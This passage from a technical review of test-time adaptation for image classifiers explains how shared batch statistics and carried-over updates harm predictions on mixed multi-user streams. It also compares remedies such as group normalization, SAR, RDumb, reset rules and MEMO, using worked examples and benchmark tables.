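A system can also blend source statistics with those of the whole batch and skip the grouping. The two-user example shows what each choice would do to user A, assuming source statistics of mean 0 and variance 1:

| Statistics applied to A's activations | Mean used | Variance used | A's mean afterwards | A's variance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
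| Whole batch | 0 | 5 | 0.89 | 0.20 |
| Half source, half batch | 0 | 3 | 1.15 | 0.33 |
| 80% source, 20% A's own | 0.4 | 1 | 1.60 | 1.00 |
| A's own | 2 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

The half-and-half blend averages two sets of statistics that are both wrong. It squeezes the activations less than the batch statistics do, but it can't correct the opposite shifts of A and B because it treats them alike. The results for α-BN agree with this. Under CrossMix, α-BN recovered nearly half of what the batch statistics had lost but was still 3.7 points worse than the source model. In the Random and Shuffle streams, where some batches are less mixed, it was nearly 2 points better than the source model.

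Researchers disagree on how the weights should depend on the batch size. The formula that Schneider and colleagues used, with $N_0 = 16$, gives the test statistics a weight of 0.2 for a batch of 4 and 0.94 for a batch of 256. *SPeaR* (2026) tried five weights on CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C with batches of 4, 16, 64 and 256 images, and an equal blend had the lowest error in every case. The weights were 0.25 apart, so the best weight could have varied somewhat with batch size, but it is unlikely to have ranged from 0.2 to 0.94.

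There is also a choice of formula for the variance. Xiao and Snoek describe a version that takes the weighted average of the two variances and adds a term for the distance between the two means. With a weight of $w$ on the test data, the extra term is

$$w(1-w)(\mu_s-\mu_t)^2.$$

The result is the variance of an actual mixture of source and test activations. The extra term is the one that raised the pooled variance from 1 to 5 in the example, now with the source data in place of the second user. The further a user's images are from the training data, the more this formula compresses their activations.

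### Statistics from a single image, or from many more

If the system computes statistics from one image at a time, the other images in the batch don't affect them. A single image has many positions per channel, so the system can compute a mean and a variance, but these depend heavily on the image's content. Suppose two of user A's photos have channel means of 1.5 and 2.5 because one shows more sky. Normalizing each photo with its own mean sets both means to 0, which loses the information about the sky.

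Methods of this kind therefore use the image only to correct the source statistics. *NOTE* (2022) introduced instance-aware batch normalization, which makes the correction only where an image's statistics differ significantly from those of the training data. In tests by Jiang and colleagues under CrossMix, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-10-C from 57.39% to 62.63%, but lowered it on CIFAR-100-C from 28.59% to 24.54% and on ImageNet-C from 25.64% to 9.73%. Its effect worsened as the number of classes grew, possibly because fine distinctions between classes suffer most when a correction removes content.

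*MixNorm* (Hu, Uzunbas and colleagues, 2021) makes a smaller correction. It pairs each image with a randomly cropped and flipped copy, computes statistics from the two together, and gives these a weight of 5%. The other 95% goes to running statistics, which start at the source values and move 0.1% of the way towards those of each new image. Hu and colleagues were early to test on all 15 corruptions shuffled together, and they varied the batch size from 1 to 200. Tent became less accurate as the batches shrank, while MixNorm stayed stable.

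MixNorm's running statistics still depend on other users' images. Each new image gets a 0.1% weight in the update, so the source statistics lose half their influence after about 690 images, which on a busy server come from hundreds of people.

Larger batches are the usual way to reduce noise in the statistics, but the variance of 5 in the two-user example is not due to noise, so a batch of 6,400 images would only measure it more precisely. Larger batches also include more users. With 1,000 equally active users, a batch of 256 contains images from about 226 of them, so most images are still the only ones from their senders. *Unraveling Batch Normalization for Realistic Test-Time Adaptation* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind the Fourier method, extends the statistics beyond the current batch to cover more classes. That makes sense for a stream from one source,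 but when requests from different users are interleaved, including earlier data adds domains as well as classes.

### Applying one domain's statistics to another

Shared statistics can hurt even when no batch is mixed. Suppose a system computes statistics from user A's images, keeps them, and then receives an image from user B. Subtracting A's mean of +2 moves B's activations from −2 to −4, twice as far from 0 as with the source statistics.

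Li Combeau, Michel and Yamasaki (2026) measured this kind of damage in *Bridging the Gap between Continual Learning and Test-Time Adaptation with Domain Preview*. Their classifier trains on labelled images from one domain after another. Before each new round of training, it adapts to unlabelled images from the next domain. It then has to classify images from all the domains so far, as when a company installs a new camera but keeps using the old ones.

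The table gives average accuracy over six benchmarks for ResNets that store no old images. The last column shows how much the adaptation changed accuracy on the domain the model had just finished training on.

| Normalization | Trained domains | New domain | Change on latest trained domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 50.6% | 30.4% | – |
| Adapted to the new domain | 39.3% | 56.4% | −27.5 points |
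| Oracle: each domain's own statistics | 64.7% | 56.7% | −0.6 points |
| DOSE | 58.6% | 55.1% | −0.5 points |

In the oracle, every evaluation batch contains a single domain, and the network normalizes each batch with that batch's own statistics. This removes almost all of the damage and keeps the gain on the new domain. The oracle also does better on the trained domains than the model without adaptation, whose stored statistics fit only the latest of those domains. The oracle figures come from two adaptation methods, while the others are medians over as many as 18, but a difference of 27 points is too large for that to explain.

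Images arriving at a deployed system have no domain labels, so Li Combeau and colleagues built DOSE to infer the domain. For each domain, DOSE records the typical means and variances of the colour channels and of the features in the network's first block. It compares a new image with these records, computes the probability that the image belongs to each domain, and weights the domains' normalization statistics accordingly. Giving DOSE the true domain changed its average score by at most 0.7 points, so the inferred probabilities were good enough for these benchmarks.

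A weakness of DOSE is that it can obtain the records only if each domain appears on its own for a while, with known start and end points. A service with user accounts could arrange this by recording statistics for each account, but an anonymous service with interleaved requests could not. DOSE also depends on the domains differing in appearance. In a benchmark where they differed in content instead, with new subtypes of each class in every domain, it scored 63.9%, compared with 63.7% for the unadapted model. It would presumably not distinguish between users who photograph different subjects with the same phone.

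The same side effect occurs outside image classification. Touko, Ellis and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Test-Time Adaptation for EMG-Based Gesture Recognition*, studied electrical signals from forearm muscles, which can control a prosthetic hand. Ten people performed seven grasps in ten sessions over five days. The signals change from session to session as electrodes move and muscles tire, so each session is its own domain. Touko and colleagues trained a network on the first five sessions, then adapted its normalization statistics to part of a later session and tested it on the rest of that session and on other sessions.

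With data from 21 gesture repetitions, accuracy on the current session rose by 12 points. With a tenth of a repetition, it hardly changed, but accuracy on the other sessions dropped by 9 points, so brief adaptation can do harm without any benefit. Unlike in *SPeaR*, the best blend of old and new statistics depended on the amount of data. Too much weight on the new statistics made the results worse with 2 or 4 repetitions, while a larger weight was better with 7 or 14.

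Accuracy on the other sessions stayed below the baseline however much data the adaptation used. It rose slightly above the baseline only with a different method, which adjusts a small set of weights while rehearsing stored training examples. Touko and colleagues point out that a real device could reset at the start of each session. A server that alternates between users with every request has no session start at which to reset.

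### Layers that use no batch statistics

The most thorough remedy is a network that never computes statistics across images. Group normalization divides the channels of a layer into groups and computes one mean and one variance per group for each image:

$$\mu_{n,g} = \frac{1}{|C_g|HW}\sum_{c\in C_g}\sum_{h,w} x_{nchw},$$

where $C_g$ is the set of channels in group $g$ of image $n$, and the variance follows in the same way. Layer normalization, the standard choice in vision transformers, computes the statistics over all the channels of one input. A prediction then can't depend on who else is in the batch.

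Group statistics preserve the contrast between channels, unlike statistics computed for each channel separately. If two channels in a group have means of 1 and 3 and the group mean is 2, subtracting 2 from both leaves the difference between them unchanged. However, layers that use group statistics correct less. When a user's camera raises only one channel out of many, the group mean barely changes and most of the shift remains. An operator also can't insert these layers into a trained batch-normalization network, because the weights have to be trained with them.

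Niu and colleagues compared batch, group and layer normalization on ImageNet-C. With batch normalization, adapting to a mixture of all 15 corruptions always gave lower accuracy than adapting to each corruption separately. With group or layer normalization, the two results were close in several tests. The difference was largest for single images at severity 5. Tent's accuracy fell to 0.1% with a batch-normalization ResNet-50, equivalent to random guessing among 1,000 classes, but rose from 29.9% to 47.7% with a layer-normalization transformer.

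Experiments by Li Combeau and colleagues are consistent with this. Adapting ResNets to the new domain, with some old images stored, lowered their average accuracy over all domains from 58.3% to 44.0%. Under the same conditions, the average accuracy of transformers barely changed, going from 73.3% to 73.4%.

Yet networks without batch statistics can still fail on mixed streams. These are the accuracies that Niu and colleagues report for the mixture of 15 corruptions:

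| Network | Severity | No adaptation | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 3 | 54.0% | 33.1% |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | 5 | 30.6% | 13.4% |
| Transformer, layer normalization | 3 | 53.8% | 70.2% |
| Transformer, layer normalization | 5 | 29.9% | 16.5% |

Tent improved the transformer by 16 points at severity 3, but in the other three cases it made the model collapse and perform worse. Both networks normalize each image independently of the others. The harm must therefore have come from Tent's updates to the scales and shifts, which carried over from one batch to the next.

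## Why updates carried from one user to the next do harm

In online adaptation, the model processes a new user's first images with weights adapted to the previous user. Later updates may correct this mismatch or enlarge it, depending largely on how much the two users' data differ.

### One jump, worked through

Take an invented classifier with two classes, dog and cat. It gives each image a score $z$, turns the score into a probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ that the image shows a dog, and predicts "dog" if $z$ is positive. On images like those in the training data, dogs score +2 and cats −2. Tent can adjust only one parameter, a shift $\beta$ that the classifier adds to every score and that starts at 0. With two classes, the derivative of the entropy is

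$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial z} = -z\,p\,(1-p),$$

so each image pushes $\beta$ in the direction of its own score. An undecided image with $z = 0$ doesn't push at all. The push is strongest at scores around ±1.5 and fades as the classifier becomes certain.

User A's camera lowers every score by 1, and user B's raises every score by 1. The table shows what happens when B takes over from A. Each push in it is the sum of the pushes from one dog and one cat.

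| Situation | $\beta$ | Dog's score | Cat's score | Combined push on $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User A, source model | 0 | +1 | −3 | +0.06 |
| User A, after adaptation | +1 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| User B, just after the jump | +1 | +4 | 0 | +0.07 |
| User B, later | +2.5 | +5.5 | +1.5 | +0.25 |
| User B, later still | +7 | +10 | +6 | +0.02 |
| For comparison: user B, source model | 0 | +3 | −1 | −0.06 |

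For user A, adaptation works. The model is less certain about the dog than the cat, so the dog has more influence on the update, and $\beta$ rises to +1, which cancels the effect of the camera. If B had come first, the same rule would have correctly moved $\beta$ towards −1. But B comes second, and the +1 left over from A adds to the +1 from B's own camera. Cats now score 0 and no longer pull $\beta$ down, while dogs still push it up. As $\beta$ rises, the cats' scores become positive, so the model mistakes them for dogs and they push $\beta$ up too. The model is then training on its own wrong predictions, and it ends up predicting "dog" for every image with great confidence.

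Switching back to user A wouldn't help. With $\beta = 7$, A's dogs would score +8 and A's cats +4, so the model would still classify every cat as a dog, and the updates would continue in the wrong direction.

If B's camera had raised scores by only 0.5, cats would have scored −0.5 after the jump, and the updates would slowly have brought $\beta$ back down. In this example, the updates can correct a combined offset of up to about 1.6.

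### The same failure in real networks

Niu and colleagues ran Tent on a transformer with layer normalization through the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C at severity 5, with the images in class order. In one test, each corruption started from the source model. In another, the model kept its updates throughout. These are some of the accuracies, in the order in which the corruptions came:

| Corruption | No adaptation | Tent, fresh start each time | Tent, updates carried on |
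|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 9.4% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
| Shot noise | 6.7% | 1.4% | 0.3% |
| Impulse noise | 8.3% | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| Fog | 47.4% | 69.3% | 0.1% |
| Brightness | 54.7% | 76.1% | 0.2% |
| Average of all 15 | 29.9% | 47.3% | 2.3% |

Shot noise ruined the model in both tests. With fresh starts, the damage was limited to the shot-noise images, but the model that kept its updates never again exceeded 0.4% accuracy, even on brightened photographs, most of which the source model gets right.

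Maharana and colleagues distinguish two kinds of damage. In error accumulation, early mistakes move the weights away from a good solution, which causes more mistakes. Catastrophic forgetting, in this field, mainly means that the adapted model loses the source model's ability to handle varied inputs.

A model can forget without collapsing. In *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, Marsden, Döbler and Yang used Tent to adapt a ResNet-50 to 40,000 images with one type of corruption, then tested it on every corruption and on clean photographs. They compared a moderate learning rate with one ten times higher. After adaptation to Gaussian noise, error at the higher rate was 2.2 points lower on Gaussian noise and 2.2 and 2.4 points lower on the two other kinds of noise, but 5.3 points higher on snow, 5.7 on low contrast and 4.6 on clean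 images. A jump between users with similar cameras may therefore do no harm, while a user with clean photos can get worse predictions because the previous user's photos were grainy.

The domain changes themselves can also trigger collapse. Marsden and colleagues found this on CIFAR-100-C, where the model became biased towards a few classes much faster when the domain changed more often.

### Why lowering entropy helps and then hurts

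Wrong predictions in the training signal can be surprisingly harmless. In *The Entropy Enigma*, Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) took images with moderate Gaussian noise and removed the 45% that the source model classified correctly. They then ran Tent on the rest, where every initial prediction was wrong. Accuracy on separate test images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when Tent used all the images.

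One explanation is that lowering entropy pulls the features of test images into tighter clusters. Features are the vectors that the network computes just before it assigns a class. At first the clusters stay close to the training features of each class, and tightening them makes the classes easier to separate. After many steps they drift away from the training features. The classifier learned its boundaries from those features, so the boundaries fit the drifted clusters less well, even if the clusters are still tight.

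To test this, the team followed a ResNet-50 over 50,000 steps of Tent on three collections of corrupted images. Clustering improved in more than 98% of cases, both while accuracy was rising and while it was falling. In the rising phase, better clustering correlated with higher accuracy (0.70). In the falling phase, greater distance from the training images correlated with lower accuracy (−0.79). The length of the rising phase depends on the data, so nobody can set a safe number of steps in advance. The distance would be a useful warning sign, but measuring it requires training data, which a deployed system often lacks.

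*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) reproduced both outcomes in a network with only a normalization layer and a linear layer. Accuracy rose at first, then either stayed high or collapsed, depending on the noise in the data. The weights kept growing throughout. In a real network, they grew explosively only after accuracy had collapsed, so their size is a poor early warning of collapse.

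### Inside a collapsing network

Niu and colleagues looked for earlier signs, using a ResNet-50 with group normalization and images with Gaussian noise. At severity 3, Tent worked and the gradients stayed about the same size. At severity 5, the gradients surged, then shrank almost to zero, while the model came to predict a single class.

They attribute the collapse to certain noisy images with very large gradients. The two-class example shows that a surge in gradient size can also be a symptom of collapse. In that example, the combined push rose from 0.07 to 0.25 as the cats crossed to the wrong side, then fell to 0.02 once the model's wrong predictions had become highly confident. Near-zero gradients make the collapsed state hard to leave.

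The features changed as well. Niu and colleagues tracked their redundancy, which is high when different components of the feature vector carry the same information:

$$R = \frac{1}{D-1}\sum_{i\neq j} r_{ij}^2,$$

where $D$ is the number of components and $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between components $i$ and $j$. They also tracked what they call inequity. They average the features of a batch, let the classifier make a prediction $\bar p$ for this average, and compute

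$$I = \log C - H(\bar p),$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. If the model treats all classes alike, an average of many different images should look like nothing in particular, and $I$ is close to 0. It approaches $\log C$ when the classifier confidently assigns even the average to one class. At severity 5, both measures were higher than at severity 3 before adaptation began. Inequity then grew faster and faster, and redundancy shot up as the model collapsed.

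The first remedy, SAR (sharpness-aware and reliable entropy minimization), skips images whose entropy exceeds $0.4 \log 1000 \approx 2.76$, because these often have large gradients. For the other images, SAR first moves the weights a small distance in the direction that raises entropy most, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where small changes to the weights have little effect on the entropy. If a running average of the entropy falls too low, SAR restores the source model.

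SAR², the successor to SAR, adds penalties on redundancy and inequity. It computes them from a stored prototype for each class, which is the running average of the features the model has assigned to that class. The penalties therefore remain usable when a batch contains few classes or a single image.

On the shuffled mixture of 15 corruptions at severity 5, the transformer's accuracy changed as follows:

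| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.9% |
| Tent | 16.5% |
| Tent, skipping high-entropy images | 55.2% |
| SAR | 57.1% |
| SAR² | 61.2% |

Most of the gain comes from the filter, which is also the simplest part. The result matters for a shared server because the updates carried over between constantly changing domains and still doubled the accuracy. A single set of weights can evidently learn something that many corruptions have in common. Unrelated users may have less in common than these 15 corruptions, which were all applied to the same kind of photographs.

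SAR was less reliable over a long run. When images came in class order and the model was never reset, SAR scored 60.9% with the transformer but only 27.4% with the group-normalization ResNet, below the source model's 30.6%. SAR² scored 63.4% and 49.3%, respectively, but took 226 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 115 for SAR and 110 for Tent.

Another experiment suggests that the state of the features helps cause collapse. When Niu and colleagues applied their feature penalties for six steps before starting ordinary Tent on Gaussian noise, Tent's accuracy with the ResNet rose from 2.6% to 33.5%.

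### Staying close to the source model

Other methods let the updates happen and pull the weights back. Marsden and colleagues average the current weights $\theta$ with the source weights $\theta_0$ after every step:

$$\theta \leftarrow a\,\theta + (1-a)\,\theta_0.$$

With $a = 0.99$, for instance, an adjustment loses 1% of its size per batch. If every update moved the weights by the same amount in the same direction, the total displacement would level off at 99 times the size of one update instead of growing indefinitely. In the experiment on Gaussian noise, averaging kept almost all of the benefit of the higher learning rate (2.1 points instead of 2.2) and reduced the extra error on clean images from 4.6 points to 1.2.

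However, averaging responds slowly to an abrupt change of user. At $a = 0.99$, half of the previous user's adjustment remains after 69 batches. A smaller $a$ would remove it sooner but would also keep the model from adapting much to any user.

CoTTA, an early method for continually changing data, resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their source values at each step. After 693 batches, half of the weights have, on average, been reset at least once. A third approach, used in EATA, is to add a penalty for weight changes to the training objective. ETA is EATA without this penalty. It is a version of Tent that skips images whose predictions are uncertain or similar to the average of earlier predictions.

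In *RDumb*, Press and colleagues tested such safeguards on much longer streams than usual. They built a benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions, in which one corruption fades into another over 7.5 million images. They also used a stream of 750,000 images with abrupt changes between 15 corruptions. The method RDumb simply runs ETA and restores the source model every 1,000 batches. The table gives accuracy for a ResNet-50 with batch normalization:

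| Method | Abrupt changes | Gradual, easy | Gradual, medium | Gradual, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| Batch statistics only | 31.5% | 42.6% | 27.9% | 6.8% |
| Tent | 15.6% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 0.5% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| ETA | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| RDumb | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

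Recomputing the batch statistics, which carries nothing from one batch to the next, beat Tent everywhere and CoTTA on all the gradual streams. The paper defines collapse as accuracy below that of the source model, a broader definition than predicting only a few classes. By that definition, restoring 0.1% of the weights per step was too little to keep CoTTA from collapsing.

EATA's penalty slows adaptation as well as drift, so EATA scored 2 points lower than ETA on the stream with abrupt changes. The penalty also failed with a vision transformer on the medium gradual stream, and strengthening it did not help. EATA scored 38.5% there, compared with 42.0% for the source model and 50.2% for RDumb.

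### How long a user has to stay

Even without collapse, carrying updates from user to user pays only if visits are long enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that the source model classifies 60% of every user's images correctly. The adapted model scores 55% for the first ten batches after a jump, while its weights still fit the previous user, and 66% from then on. Over a visit of $n$ batches, with $n$ at least 10, adaptation wins if

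$$10 \times 55 + 66\,(n-10) > 60\,n,$$

which means $n > 18.3$. A user has to stay for at least 19 batches, or 1,216 images at 64 per batch.

If visits vary in length, with the same chance of ending after each batch, adaptation gives better average accuracy than the source model once the average visit is just over 13 batches long, because the occasional long visit makes up for many short ones. But at that average, about 76% of visits end before the nineteenth batch. Those users would get worse predictions than from the source model, even though the service's average accuracy would show no loss.

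The hypothetical delay of ten batches is short. Starting from the source model, ETA took about 200 batches, or 12,500 images, to reach its best accuracy on the corruptions that Press and colleagues used for tuning, although much of the improvement came earlier. Among the WILDS domains that resemble individual users, only the hospitals have that many examples on average.

### Resets on a schedule

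RDumb resets the model every 1,000 batches to guard against slow collapse, but this does little about jumps between users. A server that handles 100 requests per second would restore the source model only about every 11 minutes, after adapting it to images from very many people.

Press and colleagues chose the interval between resets using four corruptions that they didn't include in the main test. Resetting every 125 batches gave 42.1% accuracy, every 1,000 gave 46.7% and every 2,000 gave 46.4%. If the interval is too short, each reset discards the adaptation before its benefit has peaked. A longer interval makes little difference as long as the model doesn't collapse.

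*Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) objects that accuracy drops sharply after each reset and that no single interval is likely to suit every case. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) compared accuracy in the ten batches before each of RDumb's resets with accuracy in the ten after it. About 60% of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The other 40% lowered it by 11.6 points, and the model then needed 214 batches on average to recover.

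These figures imply that each reset immediately lowers accuracy by about 2 points on average. Yet in the same paper, RDumb raised ETA's accuracy from 0.3% to 9.8% on the hard gradual stream. Resets help mostly by preventing later collapse, which a comparison of neighbouring batches cannot show.

The harm from carrying updates over is easier to see when domains switch irregularly and collapse is not a risk. Lim and colleagues repeated four corruptions 20 times with varying durations. On this sequence, ROID, the method of Marsden and colleagues, scored 36.7% on its own and 35.8% with periodic resets.

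### Resets after a detected change

A system that noticed each new user could restore the source model at the right moment. To estimate the benefit in the break-even example, suppose that the model scores 60% for the first ten batches after a reset, while it adapts afresh, and 66% after that. An immediate reset at a jump replaces ten batches at 55% with ten at 60%, which prevents 32 misclassifications. Each batch of delay adds 7 misclassifications, so a detector that takes five or more batches to notice the jump is worse than none. A false alarm in the middle of a visit replaces ten batches at 66% with ten at 60%, which adds 38 misclassifications, more than a perfect detection prevents. The trade-off between detections and false alarms is very different if the jump would have led to collapse without a reset.

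The simplest signal of a change is the model's confidence. *TestDG* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) flags a change when the average confidence of a batch differs by more than a threshold from either of the two preceding batches. This can detect a change within one batch, but the average is noisy. If the confidence of individual images has a standard deviation of 0.25, the difference between two batches of 64 from the same user has a standard deviation of 0.044. A threshold of 0.1 would then raise a false alarm about once every 42 batches, counting only the comparison with the batch just before. Raising the threshold to 0.15 would reduce this to about once every 1,450 batches, but the detector would miss more real changes. It would also miss a change between two very different users whose images happen to give the same average confidence.

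False alarms do much less harm in Lee and colleagues' method because it doesn't reset the network. After each alarm, the method saves a summary of the previous domain and trains the network to produce features that don't reveal which domain an image came from. If the alarm is false, it only does this within a single domain. They argue that the changes the method misses tend to be mild, which is plausible for weather but less so for users who differ in subject matter.

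Lim and colleagues look for signs that the model is about to collapse, rather than for a new domain. They average the raw class scores over a batch, convert the average into probabilities $\hat p$, and define the concentration as the negative entropy $-H(\hat p)$, which is high when the model favours a few classes. When the concentration exceeds its running average, the system resets at least half of the layers, starting from the output, where damage from wrong training signals tends to begin. Accuracy after a harmful reset fell by only 2.5 points on average, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214.

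They also compared this trigger with older ones, adding each to ROID and averaging over the three gradual streams:

| Reset rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No resets | 33.9% |
| Very high confidence (SAR's rule) | 31.7% |
| Large distance from the source data | 32.4% |
| Every 1,000 batches | 34.5% |
| Rising concentration, partial reset | 37.3% |

Two of the rules that reset the model when they detect a change did worse than never resetting, so these rules are not necessarily better than resetting on a timer. In the test with irregular switching, the full method of Lim and colleagues, which also pulls important weights back towards their values from before the reset, raised ROID's score from 36.7% to 40.1%.

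An abrupt shift can raise or lower the concentration. A sudden rise often triggers a reset even though the model isn't collapsing, while a sudden fall triggers nothing. For example, switching from a customer with varied holiday photos to one who photographs only dogs would probably cause a reset, but the opposite switch would not. Lim and colleagues regard the unplanned resets as useful because they help keep the wrong adjustments from carrying into a new domain. In one of their experiments, making the trigger more sensitive caused more false alarms and still improved accuracy. This result contradicts only the numbers in the invented example, since false alarms do little harm when a reset is partial and the model recovers quickly.

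When images arrive one at a time, there is no batch to average over. In *Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting*, Doloriel, Zhang and colleagues (2026) erase about 10% and then 20% of each image and measure how much the entropy of the prediction changes. Large changes suggest that the prediction rests on fragile evidence. Their system keeps a running average of this sensitivity, giving each new image a weight of 10%. After the first 50 images, it restores the source model whenever the average exceeds seven times its lowest value so far.

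The smoothing prevents one odd picture from causing a reset, but it also delays resets. If the sensitivity jumps from 1 to 10, the average passes 7 after 11 images. With a jump to 8 it takes 19 images, and a jump to 6 never triggers a reset. The lowest value also comes from the whole stream, so one customer with very easy pictures could set it so low that a later customer's ordinary pictures look like a failing model. Under this rule, the system would then reset at every image until the average came down.

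Doloriel and colleagues tested each ImageNet-C corruption in one long run and report an error of 37.1%, the lowest among the methods they compared. On a busy server with interleaved requests, their running average would mix data from the last few dozen users. The batch-based signals would also barely change, because each batch would contain a similar mixture of users. Detectors could still catch a collapse in progress, but they couldn't tell when one user's image follows another's. To avoid all carry-over, a service has to return to the source model after every input.

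## Training for consistent predictions on augmented copies of one input

In a system that resets after every input, each prediction depends only on that input, the source weights $\theta_0$ and any random alterations $a_1, \ldots, a_B$ that the system applies to the image:

$$\hat{y}_t = F(x_t, a_1, \ldots, a_B;\, \theta_0).$$

Shuffling requests from different users would not change the predictions, except through randomness in the augmentations, so a method of this kind has the same expected accuracy on a mixed stream as on a steady one.

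The drawback is that the system has only one unlabelled image to learn from, which was too little for Tent in classification. Altered copies of the image supply a second signal. A photo of a dog still shows a dog after a small rotation or a change of colour, so a model that predicts "dog" for one copy and "cat" for another must be wrong at least once. A consistency loss penalizes such differences in prediction.

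### One step of MEMO

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with almost any trained classifier. The name stands for marginal entropy minimization with one test point. The system first makes $B$ altered copies $\tilde{x}_i = a_i(x)$ of the image and averages the model's predictions for them:

$$\bar{p}(y) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} p_{\theta_0}(y \mid \tilde{x}_i).$$

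It then takes one gradient step that lowers the entropy of this average, with learning rate $\eta$,

$$\theta' = \theta_0 - \eta\,\nabla_\theta H(\bar{p}),$$

and predicts the most probable class for the original image under the new weights, $\arg\max_y p_{\theta'}(y \mid x)$. Before the next image arrives, it goes back to $\theta_0$.

Unlike Tent, MEMO updates all the weights. For a ResNet-50, Zhang and colleagues used 64 copies and a learning rate of 0.00025. They made the copies with AugMix, which applies random chains of simple image operations and blends the results. AugMix was designed without operations that resemble the corruptions in the test sets, so the gains cannot come from copies that imitate those corruptions. In networks with batch normalization, MEMO also blends the image's own normalization statistics with the stored ones, giving the image's statistics a weight of 1/17.

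Predicting from $\bar{p}$ without updating the model is called test-time augmentation. It is much older than MEMO and is the natural baseline, since it shows how much the augmented copies help on their own.

### Confidence and agreement

MEMO's loss is the entropy of the average prediction, which is different from the average of the entropies. Suppose the model predicts (0.9, 0.1) for one copy and (0.1, 0.9) for another. Each prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the average entropy is also 0.325, exactly as if the copies agreed. The average prediction is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 0.693. Only the second measure registers the disagreement. In general,

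$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p^{(i)}) + D,$$

where $D$ is the disagreement between the copies, known as the Jensen–Shannon divergence. It is 0 when all the predictions are identical and 0.368 in this example.

The gradients differ as well. With two classes, let $p_i$ be the probability of the first class for copy $i$. A downhill step on the average entropy pushes that copy's score for the first class by

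$$\frac{1}{B}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i},$$

while a step on MEMO's loss pushes it by

$$\frac{1}{B}\,p_i(1-p_i)\,\log\frac{\bar{p}}{1-\bar{p}}.$$

In the first formula the direction depends on the copy's own prediction, in the second on the average. Three copies show the effect:

| Copy | Prediction | Push from average entropy | Push from MEMO's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.066 | +0.016 |
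| 2 | (0.9, 0.1) | +0.066 | +0.016 |
| 3 | (0.1, 0.9) | −0.066 | +0.016 |

Minimizing average entropy moves the prediction for the third copy further from the other two, while minimizing MEMO's loss moves all three towards the majority. With only the first and third copies, the average prediction would be a tie, so MEMO's loss would be at its maximum but its gradient would be zero.

With more than two classes, lowering the entropy of the average prediction does not guarantee more agreement either. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (Sukumar and Thayasiyam, 2026) constructs a case with three copies and four classes in which a step lowers this entropy from 1.0714 to 1.0699 while the disagreement rises from 0.3709 to 0.3714. The entropy falls because the individual predictions become more confident, which outweighs the growing disagreement.

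Most of MEMO's benefit remains without an explicit penalty on disagreement between the copies. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its loss with the average entropy of the individual predictions, the error on CIFAR-10-C was 20.0% instead of 19.6%. On ImageNet-C, with a vision transformer, the corruption error was 41.2 instead of 40.6, compared with 49.4 for the unadapted model. On ImageNet-A, the simpler loss was 0.1 points better. One reason may be that the model uses the same weights for every copy, so a step that makes it more confident in one class on most copies tends to do the same on the rest.

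They also tested a loss that compares the copies in pairs using cross-entropy. This loss rewards confidence as well as agreement, although they describe it as rewarding only agreement. When two predictions are identical, their cross-entropy equals their entropy, so it is 0.693 if both copies give (0.5, 0.5) and 0.325 if both give (0.9, 0.1). The loss also scored 20.0% on CIFAR-10-C, but because it rewards confidence too, this result doesn't show how much agreement alone helps.

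### What MEMO gained

The table shows results for a ResNet-50 and for RVT\*-small, a vision transformer designed for robustness. ImageNet-C figures are mean corruption errors, and the others are percentages of images misclassified, so lower is better throughout.

| Method | ResNet-50: C | R | A | Transformer: C | R | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 63.9 | 100.0 | 49.4 | 52.3 | 73.9 |
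| Average over copies, no update | 77.9 | 61.3 | 98.4 | 53.0 | 49.0 | 68.9 |
| Single-image statistics only | 71.4 | 61.1 | 99.4 | 48.0 | 51.1 | 74.4 |
| MEMO | 69.9 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 40.6 | 43.8 | 69.8 |
| Tent, reset after each batch | 64.7 | 61.0 | 99.7 | – | – | – |
| Tent, online | 54.4 | 57.7 | 99.8 | 46.8 | 50.7 | 82.1 |

MEMO lowered the ResNet's corruption error by 6.8 points, but 5.3 of those points came from the single-image statistics. Zhang and colleagues also tried a step on the entropy of the prediction for the original image alone. This gave an error of 70.4, so the copies lowered the ResNet's error by about half a point. They helped the transformer far more, lowering its error from 47.9 with the original image alone to 40.6 with MEMO.

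With the ResNet on ImageNet-C, online Tent had an error of 54.4, much lower than MEMO's, but on a steady stream where thousands of images in a row had the same corruption. In the mixed batches of Jiang and colleagues, Tent did worse than the source model. The order of the images would not change MEMO's result. With the transformer, MEMO beat online Tent even on a steady stream.

The case for adapting to one image at a time is clearest on ImageNet-A, whose images have no style in common. Tent raised the transformer's error there by 8.2 points, while MEMO lowered it by 4.1. MEMO also lowered the ImageNet-A error of a large ResNeXt network, pre-trained on billions of Instagram images, from 54.9% to 43.2%. Averaging predictions over the augmented copies lowered it to 49.1%.

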